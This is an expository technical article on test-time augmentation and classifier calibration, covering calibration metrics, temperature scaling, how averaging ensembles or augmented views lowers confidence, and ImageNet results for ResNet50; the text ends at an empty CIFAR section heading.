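# Test-time augmentation as a calibration tool: when averaging over altered inputs improves probability estimates

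## What calibration means and how test-time augmentation works

Test-time augmentation is a way of getting predictions out of a classifier after its training has finished. Rather than run the model once on an input, the user makes several altered copies of that input, for instance a photograph flipped left to right, cropped a little tighter or slightly brightened, runs the same model on every copy and combines the results. Practitioners took the method up mainly to get more answers right. It also changes the probabilities attached to those answers, and the change may or may not bring them closer to the truth. That is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the predictions that a calibrated model makes at 70%, 70% are right. (Papers often shorten the method's name to TTA, which also stands for test-time adaptation, a family of methods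 for adjusting a model to the data it meets in use.)

### Logits, probabilities and overconfidence

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of $K$ classes. A neural network first computes one number for each class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

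Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the prediction. For example, doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87.

Calibration in its usual sense concerns only this top probability. A model is perfectly calibrated if $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the true class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which surveys 82 metrics, distinguishes this top-class calibration from two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to be right, and full calibration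 requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. A doctor who must weigh an unlikely but dangerous diagnosis needs more than top-class calibration.

Trained networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeds the share of their predictions that are correct. This is partly because the training loss for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, each with probability 0.9, its average loss is about 0.105. Training can then lower the loss only by enlarging the logits to push those probabilities towards 1. Since no training example is misclassified, none raises the loss as the logits grow. On new inputs, the network gets some answers wrong, so its confidence is too high.

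Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities on those images got worse. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration. Memorising the training set cannot fully explain overconfidence either. Lane cites a theoretical result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a model with few parameters, is overconfident even when data are plentiful.

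Not all models are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested several recent image models on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident, with confidence below accuracy. Lowering confidence improves the calibration of an overconfident model but worsens that of an underconfident one, so a model's initial calibration matters a good deal for test-time augmentation.

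### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

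Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other forty have a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, often written as 8%.

If the forty less confident predictions instead had an accuracy of 0.70, they would be underconfident by 0.05 rather than overconfident by 0.05. The ECE would still be 0.08, because the absolute value discards the sign. The direction of the error can be found by comparing mean confidence with accuracy, or by drawing a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. An overconfident model's points fall below the diagonal. The changed example also shows how much the ECE depends on the bins. If all 100 predictions go into a single bin, the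 mean confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.79, so the ECE falls to 0.04 because the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also points out this effect.

The ECE can change even with the choice between bins of equal width, as Guo and colleagues used, and bins holding equal numbers of predictions, as Hekler and colleagues used. Small samples also add a bias. Ten predictions at a confidence of 0.75 cannot be right exactly 7.5 times, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.05 in that bin. According to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), the bias depends strongly on the number of bins. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) add in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that it may differ between models, which makes small differences in ECE hard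 to interpret.

A deeper problem is that a forecaster can score well on ECE without distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose an event happens in 30% of cases and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.3. Over many cases the forecast matches the frequency, so the ECE is close to zero. The event actually has a 10% chance in half of the cases and a 50% chance in the other half. A second forecaster can tell the halves apart but states 0.05 and 0.60, for an ECE of 0.075. ECE therefore ranks the first forecaster higher, even though that forecaster ignores all information about the individual case. The problem gets worse in small samples, where a constant forecast can get a lower ECE than a forecaster who knows and states the true probabilities, as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine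 Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) found that trivial recalibration methods can look state-of-the-art when a paper reports calibration alone.

The Brier score avoids this. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, with $o_{ik}$ equal to 1 if $k$ is the true class of input $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - o_{ik})^2$$

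The formula for the Brier score varies between papers. Ashukha and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which makes the score a thousand times smaller on ImageNet. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (Conde, Barros and colleagues, 2023) uses a second version that scores only the top class. Brier scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

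The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For a single yes-or-no event the reason takes one line of algebra. If the event has probability $p$ and the forecaster states $x$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $x = p$. The two terms on the right also explain what the score measures. Averaged over all forecasts, with $p$ as the observed frequency among cases that received the forecast $x$, the first term is calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the forecaster sorts cases into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain. The constant forecaster has no calibration error and a refinement term of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The informed forecaster has a calibration term of about 0.006 and a refinement term of 0.17, for a total of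 about 0.176, and so wins.

The same decomposition means that the Brier score moves with accuracy. A model that separates the classes better gets a lower score even if its calibration has not improved at all. The negative log-likelihood, which is also a proper scoring rule, behaves alike:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability the model gave the true class of input $i$. This is the training objective from above, computed on new data. Guo and colleagues write it as a sum, without dividing by $n$. This metric penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does: an input whose true class received a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one whose true class received zero has an infinite loss. Across the models that Ashukha and colleagues compared, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86.

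Test-time augmentation can change both a model's accuracy and its calibration, so a lower Brier score after averaging does not by itself show that the probabilities are better calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that averaging the predictions of several models can improve a proper score while creating or increasing miscalibration. Experiments therefore need to report a proper score, a calibration measure and accuracy together.

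### Post-hoc calibrators

Other methods can improve calibration with less computation than test-time augmentation. One is a post-hoc calibrator, a rule fitted after training that maps a model's outputs to better calibrated probabilities. Fitting it requires a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the validation set. A temperature of 2 turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.67. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Histogram binning sorts the validation predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but the positions of the steps are also fitted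 to the data, and a higher input probability never yields a lower output. With more than two classes, Guo and colleagues applied both methods to one class at a time and then rescaled the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted class and reduce accuracy.

The table shows ECE in percent, measured with 15 bins, for five of their networks.

| Data and network | No calibrator | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
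|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet 5 | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| Film reviews (two classes), TreeLSTM | 6.63 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Reuters news, DAN 3 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.91 |

One fitted number removed most of the calibration error on the image tasks, and finding it took a fraction of a second. On the Reuters articles, where the network was already well calibrated, all three methods made the ECE slightly worse. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger comparison, covered dozens of calibrators on nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs. Binning methods ranked well by ECE but often left the Brier score worse than no calibration, while smooth functions did better.

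Post-hoc calibration relies on the validation data resembling the data encountered in use. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of their underconfident models, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet images. On heavily corrupted versions of the images, however, it raised the ECE of another recent model, EVA, by 0.034 compared with no calibration. Such a systematic difference between training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

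A calibrator of this kind also uses only the model's output. It applies the same correction to two photographs that receive identical probabilities, even if a small crop would flip the model's answer to one but not the other. Test-time augmentation collects this extra information, so it can improve refinement as well as calibration. A post-hoc calibrator cannot improve refinement because, as Berta and colleagues point out, no function of a model's output can lower the refinement error.

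### The procedure, and two ways to combine

The user first chooses alterations that should leave the right answer unchanged. Which ones do so depends on the task, since a cat flipped left to right is still a cat, but a handwritten "b" becomes a "d". The user then applies the alterations to the input to make altered copies, called views. A flip yields one view, while random crops or random changes of brightness can yield any number. The original, or clean, input may also be one of the views. The model runs on each view separately, so $N$ views take $N$ times the computation of one. The user has to store only one model, unlike with a deep ensemble, in which several separately trained networks each make a prediction.

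The last step combines the $N$ predictions, most simply by averaging the probabilities. If $T_i$ is the $i$-th alteration and $f$ the function from inputs to logits, then

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f(T_i(x))\bigr)_y.$$

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) points out that this formula assumes the model's average output over the altered copies is close to its output on the clean input. A network that wasn't trained on such alterations may violate this assumption badly.

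The main alternative is to average the logits and apply the softmax once at the end. If three views in a two-class problem give the first class probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average probability is 0.75. The corresponding logits (log odds) are 2.94, 2.20 and −0.41. Their mean is 1.58, which converts back to a probability of about 0.83. A third option, counting votes, gives two views out of three, or 0.67. *StableTTA* (2026) notes that these rules can produce different winning classes when the logits of the views lie far apart.

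Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling, and it gives extreme views more weight. If the first view had given 0.999 instead of 0.95, the average of the probabilities would rise only from 0.75 to 0.77, whereas averaging the logits would give 0.95. Averaging probabilities is more cautious, since the resulting confidence can never exceed the mean confidence of the views.

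Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared averaging logits with averaging probabilities in a 2022 workshop paper, *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*. They used ensembles of five networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Accuracy was nearly the same with either method. For overconfident networks, switching from probabilities to logits raised the mean confidence from 89% to 96% and the ECE from 3.0% to 7.4%. For networks made underconfident by strong regularisation, the same switch lowered the ECE from 5.2% to 2.5%. These ensembles gave the same image to different networks, and one network given several views may behave differently, but averaging logits gives large logits more influence in both cases.

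Because squared error is convex, the Brier score of the averaged probabilities is never worse than the mean Brier score of the individual views. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), on combining repeated forecasts of one event, notes that the proof fails for logits, although logit averaging did well there in practice. The three views above show that the guarantee can fail for logits. If the second class is the true one, the views' squared errors on the first class's probability are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.62. Averaging probabilities lowers the error to 0.56, while averaging logits raises it to 0.69. For the negative log-likelihood, the guarantee holds for both methods, as *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) proves. In the example, the views' mean of 1.94 falls to 1.39 with probabilities and to 1.77 with logits.

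All of these guarantees compare the combined prediction with the average view, but the user's alternative is a single run on the clean input. If the alterations make the model worse, the combined prediction can be better than the average view and still worse than that single run. For example, if the clean input was the view at 0.95 and the first class is the true one, averaging in the other two views raises the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0625. None of the guarantees applies to ECE.

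### From accuracy to uncertainty

Augmentation began as a way to enlarge small training sets with altered copies of their examples. Its use at test time grew out of image recognition, where researchers ran a network on several crops of each test photograph and averaged the outputs to gain accuracy. Medical imaging groups did much the same with flips and rotations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, list earlier uses on skin lesions and lung nodules and describe them as ad hoc, with no theory behind them.

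In 2018, Ayhan and Berens used disagreement between the predictions for differently altered copies of a retinal photograph as a sign that the diagnosis was uncertain. Wang and colleagues then formalized the approach for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of a scan belong to an organ or tumour. They modelled a scan as one of many that the scanner could have produced of the same patient, $X = \mathcal{T}_\beta(X_0) + e$, where $X_0$ is the underlying image, $\mathcal{T}_\beta$ is a transformation such as a rotation, and $e$ is noise. The procedure draws a random transformation and random noise, undoes them, segments the result and transforms the segmentation back. After many draws, the most frequent label at each pixel is the prediction, and the entropy of the labels, $-\sum_m \hat{p}_m \ln \hat{p}_m$ with $\hat{p}_m$ the share of draws giving label $m$, is the measure of uncertainty.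 If 18 of 20 draws give one label and 2 give another, the entropy is 0.33; an even split between two labels gives 0.69. On magnetic resonance scans of fetal brains and brain tumours, this measure reduced overconfident errors and indicated uncertainty better than test-time dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

Entropy of this kind ranks pixels or patients by uncertainty, but it is not a probability that can be checked against an observed frequency, so the early medical work left calibration largely unexamined. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022) reviewed 22 studies. Four used test-time augmentation, and two of those reported a version of ECE. Conde and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, apart from their own preliminary study, they knew of no work on how test-time augmentation affects ECE or the Brier score. They had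 overlooked the two medical studies, but there was little published work.

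## Why averaging lowers confidence, shown on ensembles of networks

By 2023, several researchers had studied how averaging affects calibration in deep ensembles, where every network receives the same input. Test-time augmentation also ends by averaging several lists of probabilities into one, and some effects of averaging follow from arithmetic alone.

### Two inequalities

Call each network or view a member, and let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that member $i$ of $N$ gives to class $k$. No entry in a member's list exceeds the largest entry, so $p_{ik} \le \max_j p_{ij}$. Averaging both sides over the members gives a bound that holds for every class, including the class with the highest average:

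$$\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j p_{ij}$$

The left side is the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the mean confidence of the members. An averaged prediction is therefore never more confident than its members are on average. The two sides are equal when all members predict the same class, so confidence falls only on inputs where members disagree. In the earlier example, three views gave the first of two classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The third view predicts the second class with confidence 0.60, so the mean confidence is 0.82, while the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.75. Averaging the logits gave 0.83, slightly above the mean, so the inequality does not hold when logits are averaged.

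A second inequality concerns entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities and grows as they become more even. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, point out that entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Averaging can raise entropy in this way even when the members agree on the class. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.8, the same as the members' mean confidence. The members' entropies are 0.33 and 0.61, with a mean of 0.47, but the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.50.

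For two classes, the 2020 preprint of *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* gives an exact formula for the loss of confidence. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the stated probability of the event. The formula uses the quantity

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

The first term is the squared error that actually occurs and the second is the squared error that the stated probabilities imply. $D$ is zero for a calibrated model, positive for one whose errors are larger than its probabilities imply (overconfident), and negative for one whose errors are smaller (underconfident). For the average $\bar{p}$ of $N$ members,

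$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i - p_j)^2\bigr].$$

If every member is calibrated, the first term is zero, and any difference between members makes the result negative. The average is therefore underconfident unless the members are identical, and the underconfidence grows as they disagree more. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* also covers more than two classes and methods other than simple averaging, and finds that a combination of calibrated models is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

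Like the guarantees for the Brier score, both inequalities compare the average with its members, not with the clean input. Suppose a model classifies a small bird in a wide landscape with a confidence of 0.60, and two tighter crops raise this to 0.80 and 0.85. The average of the three is 0.75, which is higher than the confidence on the clean image. The inequalities also leave out accuracy, and calibration depends on both confidence and accuracy.

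### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Let $c$ be a model's mean confidence on a test set and $a$ its accuracy. Their difference is the weighted sum of the signed gaps in the bins, whereas the ECE adds up the same gaps without their signs. A sum whose terms can cancel is never larger in size than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|c - a| \le \mathrm{ECE}.$$

Suppose averaging lowers the mean confidence $c$ by $u$ and raises the accuracy $a$ by $v$. The gap $g = c - a$ becomes $g - (u + v)$, which is closer to zero than $g$ exactly when $0 < u + v <2g$. Averaging therefore helps an overconfident model when its gap is more than half of $u + v$. If the model is underconfident, $g$ is negative and any positive $u + v$ widens the gap.

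Two invented models show how averaging can improve or worsen calibration. In both, averaging lowers mean confidence by 0.05 and raises accuracy by 0.01, so confidence falls by 0.06 relative to accuracy. The first model starts with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.85. Averaging changes these to 0.87 and 0.86, which shrinks the gap from 0.07 to 0.01. The second model starts at 0.86 and 0.85 and moves to 0.81 and 0.86, so its gap grows from 0.01 to 0.05 and it switches from overconfidence to underconfidence.

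The gap is only a lower bound on ECE. After averaging, the second model's ECE must be at least 0.05, but the first model's may be well above 0.01 if its overconfident and underconfident bins cancel out.

Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if every member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, and the averaged prediction is more accurate than the members are on average, then the averaged prediction must be underconfident. They calibrated the members of three ensembles on CIFAR-100, each built from a different kind of network, and all three averaged predictions were underconfident.

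### Averages of thirty networks

Rahaman and Thiery tested how averaging affects networks trained on little data, for example 1,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for CIFAR-100. They trained 30 networks per dataset and drew reliability curves for each network and for their average. The single networks were underconfident on CIFAR-10, overconfident on CIFAR-100 and close to calibrated on Imagewoof, a set of dog photographs taken from ImageNet. The average was less confident than the single networks on all three datasets, which improved calibration only on CIFAR-100.

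Whether single networks are overconfident depends partly on how they were trained. Mixup, a common way of enlarging a training set, blends two training examples and their labels:

$$x^\star = \gamma x + (1-\gamma)x', \qquad y^\star = \gamma y + (1-\gamma)y'$$

Here $\gamma$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a cat photograph and a dog photograph are blended into one image, in which each pixel is 0.7 times the cat's value plus 0.3 times the dog's, and the label is "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". A network trained on such labels learns to give less extreme probabilities. The photographs it classifies after training are not blended, so its confidence on them is often too low.

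Rahaman and Thiery then averaged 20 models trained with mixup on the full CIFAR datasets. Some came from SWAG, which samples new weights near the trained ones, and others from test-time dropout. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Data | Source of the 20 models | Single model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 3.17 | 4.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 6.55 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 3.34 | 5.49 |
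| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 4.92 | 9.05 |

Averaging worsened calibration in all four cases. It worsened more for 30 networks trained separately with mixup on little data. On CIFAR-100, averaging these networks raised accuracy from 46.8% to 55.3% and lowered the Brier score from 0.674 to 0.623, but raised the ECE from 5.4% to 17.8%. Averaging improved accuracy and the Brier score but worsened the ECE on all five datasets in the preprint.

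Most of the increase in calibration error came from the first few members. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. This is expected from the two-class formula. If every pair of members differs by the same amount on average, the confidence loss is proportional to $1 - 1/N$, so four members cause three quarters of the loss that an unlimited number would.

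### Compounding underconfidence

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) independently found the same problem in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They compared deep ensembles of four networks with BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive method whose four members share most of their weights. They also devised a correction to mixup. The table shows ECE in percent on ordinary test images.

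| Ensemble and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, no mixup | 0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep ensemble, mixup | 6.15 | 9.42 |
| Deep ensemble, corrected mixup | 1.92 | 5.22 |
| BatchEnsemble, no mixup | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| BatchEnsemble, mixup | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| BatchEnsemble, corrected mixup | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Mixup and averaging each reduce a network's overconfidence. Together they lower confidence too far, which Wen and colleagues call compounding underconfidence. Wen and colleagues saw the same effect when they combined ensembles with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to the others in every training label.

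The correction, CAMixup, checks after each pass through the training data whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on each class, using 2,500 images held out from training. The next pass applies mixup only to the overconfident classes. On CIFAR-10, hard classes such as cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and easy ones such as cars and ships in fewer than 10%. CAMixup lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. It worked well for BatchEnsemble but only partly for deep ensembles, which remained worse calibrated than without mixup. On ImageNet, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and CAMixup reduced it to 1.5%.

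Augmentations that do not change the label, such as flips and crops, should not cause this problem, and Wen and colleagues conclude that they combine safely with ensembles. Their evidence comes from AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one photograph and keeps its label. With AugMix, the ECE of deep ensembles fell from 0.78% to 0.59% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 2.1% to 5.13% on CIFAR-100, which weakens their conclusion.

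Underconfidence can be useful under distribution shift, where networks tend to become overconfident. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, mixup lowered the deep ensemble's ECE from 13.8% to 8.9%. But this benefit is not guaranteed. In Rahaman and Thiery's test on noisy CIFAR-10 images, averaging the predictions of networks trained with mixup on only 1,000 photographs raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%.

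### Average first, then calibrate

Fitting a temperature to each network separately is the natural but wrong way to calibrate an ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery showed this with networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup.

| Prediction | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.308 |
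| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 0.396 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.331 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the networks first made their average worse calibrated than it would have been with no temperature. The inequalities show why some miscalibration was unavoidable. The calibrated networks had an ECE of 2.1%, so their mean confidence was at most 72.9%, which is 2.1 points above their accuracy of 70.8%. Their average could not be more confident than that, but it was right 78.4% of the time, so its ECE had to be at least 5.5%. The measured ECE was higher, at 13.2%, presumably because the networks often disagreed about the class.

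Fitting the temperature after averaging solves the problem because the fit then takes into account both the loss of confidence and the gain in accuracy. Averaged probabilities have no logits of their own, so the logarithms of the probabilities take their place:

$$p^\star_k = \frac{\bar{p}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar{p}_j^{\,1/T}}$$

With $T = 0.5$, averaged probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.90 and 0.10. As with ordinary temperature scaling, accuracy does not change. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments the best temperature was below 1, so the averages needed sharpening. A standard single network usually needs a temperature above 1.

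A small validation set can be enough to fit the temperature, though the result varies depending on which images are used. With 50 CIFAR-10 validation images, a single temperature cut the ECE of the averaged mixup networks from 13.9% to an average of 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between validation sets.

Fitting the temperature to the averaged prediction matters more than whether it is applied before or after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery also tried applying one shared temperature to every network before averaging, with its value chosen to suit the average. This temperature left the single networks slightly overconfident and the average nearly calibrated, and the results were about as good as with a temperature applied after averaging. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) also found almost no difference between the two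 versions. Applying the temperature afterwards is simpler and never changes the predicted class.

The experiments of Rahaman and Thiery, Wu and Gales, and Wen and colleagues date from 2020 and 2021, when many researchers assumed that averaging networks improves calibration by itself. Later results are consistent with these experiments. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations to predict the phase of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. The single networks were well calibrated, and each average had a worse ECE than almost all of its members. Fitting a separate temperature for each forecast month after averaging brought the ECE back into the range of the single networks.

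Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that giving each network its own temperature improved the single networks' calibration on CIFAR-10 but worsened the ensemble's, as in the earlier work. Fitting one shared temperature to the ensemble improved its ECE on photographs, tabular data and news articles, often only modestly, but it could harm a network trained to classify graphs from a few thousand examples.

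*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) still uses the reverse order, calibrating each of five networks separately and then averaging their probabilities of cancer. The average decides whether a nodule can be ruled out or ruled in. The two-class formula implies that this average is underconfident if the networks are calibrated but disagree, so some nodules may not be ruled out even though their true risk is below the threshold.

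### From networks to views

The two inequalities and the gap condition apply to any lists of probabilities, so they hold for views as well as networks. The dropout results are the closest parallel to test-time augmentation, since dropout also draws many predictions from one trained network. McAfee and Barnes note that the underconfidence can affect any method that gains accuracy by averaging probabilities.

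Test-time augmentation, however, may not improve accuracy. The networks in a deep ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so each is, on average, as accurate as the single network a user would otherwise run. But a model may make more mistakes on altered images than on clean ones. If it does, averaging may lower both confidence and accuracy, and the gap between them can widen or narrow.

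Altered views of one input may also disagree by a different amount than the networks in an ensemble do. All views pass through the same weights and so share many of the same mistakes. If a network was trained on flips, its output may barely change when an input is flipped at test time, so averaging changes neither its accuracy nor its confidence much. Severe crops or colour changes can cause a lot of disagreement, and so a large loss of confidence, without making the answers any better.

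As with ensembles, the temperature should be fitted to the averaged prediction, with the same kinds and number of views the model will receive in use. A temperature fitted to predictions on clean inputs does not account for the averaging, and the best temperature falls as views are added.

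## ImageNet and CIFAR classifiers: the strength and number of augmented views

In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues compared ways of averaging neural network predictions, each with and without test-time augmentation. For ImageNet, they trained 50 separate copies of ResNet50, a 50-layer network. In the ordinary deep ensemble, every copy classified the same central crop of a photograph, the usual unaugmented input. In the augmented ensemble, each copy classified its own random view, a crop of random size and position that was rescaled and, half of the time, flipped left to right. An ensemble of ten needed ten model runs either way, so augmentation changed the result without extra computation.

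Augmentation lowered the error of the 50-network ensemble from 20.63% to 19.39% but worsened its log-likelihood. After Ashukha and colleagues fitted a temperature to each ensemble, the augmented one had the better log-likelihood too.

### The calibrated log-likelihood

The plain ensemble was already close to its best temperature. Averaging over views as well as networks adds disagreement, which lowers confidence further and probably left the augmented ensemble underconfident. Its probabilities still contained more information about the right answer than the plain ensemble's, but they needed rescaling.

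Ashukha and colleagues therefore proposed comparing methods by the calibrated log-likelihood, the log-likelihood at the best temperature. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it is

$$\mathrm{cNLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p^\star_{i,y_i},$$

where $p^\star_{i,y_i}$ is the probability of the true class of input $i$ after the fitted temperature has rescaled the averaged prediction. To avoid fitting and scoring on the same images, they split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on each half and scored it on the other. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the results.

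An invented two-class example shows how skipping this step can reverse a comparison. Model A always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, for a negative log-likelihood of 0.50. Model B always gives its predicted class 0.60 but is right 85% of the time, for a worse score of 0.57. A temperature of about 0.23 raises B's 0.60 to 0.85 and improves its score to 0.42, while A is already at its best temperature. Fitting this one parameter therefore makes B the better model.

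The calibrated log-likelihood is computed after temperature scaling, so any improvement from augmentation is one that temperature scaling alone could not have produced. But because temperature scaling removes much of the calibration error before scoring, the metric does not measure how well calibrated the raw probabilities are. It also correlates with accuracy even more strongly than the plain log-likelihood does, at above 0.95 across the models that Ashukha and colleagues tested.

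### One network on many views, or many networks

The table gives the calibrated negative log-likelihood for ResNet50 on ImageNet. A single run on the clean input scores 0.938.

| Model runs per photograph | One network, a new view each run | Separate networks, clean input | Separate networks, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

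At equal computation, separate networks always beat one network on several views, but the gap shrinks from 0.077 at five runs to 0.017 at fifty. One network on 50 views matches ten networks on the clean input, at 0.805. Compared with a single run, this raises the geometric mean probability of the true class from 39% to 45%.

With only five networks, augmentation made the calibrated score worse, from 0.823 to 0.855. Adjusting the temperature cannot reverse this, so the ensemble must have lost information because of the augmented views. Ashukha and colleagues used the standard random crop from ImageNet training. With the default settings of PyTorch, the library they used, this crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph and may miss the object altogether. Five views are too few to dilute the bad ones, but ten or more appear to be enough.

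Ashukha and colleagues also traced the damaged calibration to these extreme crops. Milder crops removed the problem, and the averaged probabilities were then usable without a temperature. But they did not recommend milder crops in every case, because severe augmentation followed by a temperature can give much better final results. Users should therefore choose mild crops unless they have labelled validation data to fit a temperature, in which case they can use stronger ones.

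Changing the input also worked far better than changing the weights of a single network. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation replace a network's fixed weights with random draws around them. With 50 weight draws on the clean input, they scored 0.920 and 0.934, hardly better than the single run. With augmentation, they scored 0.805 and 0.809, no better than the ordinary network on 50 views.

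### Smaller gains on CIFAR

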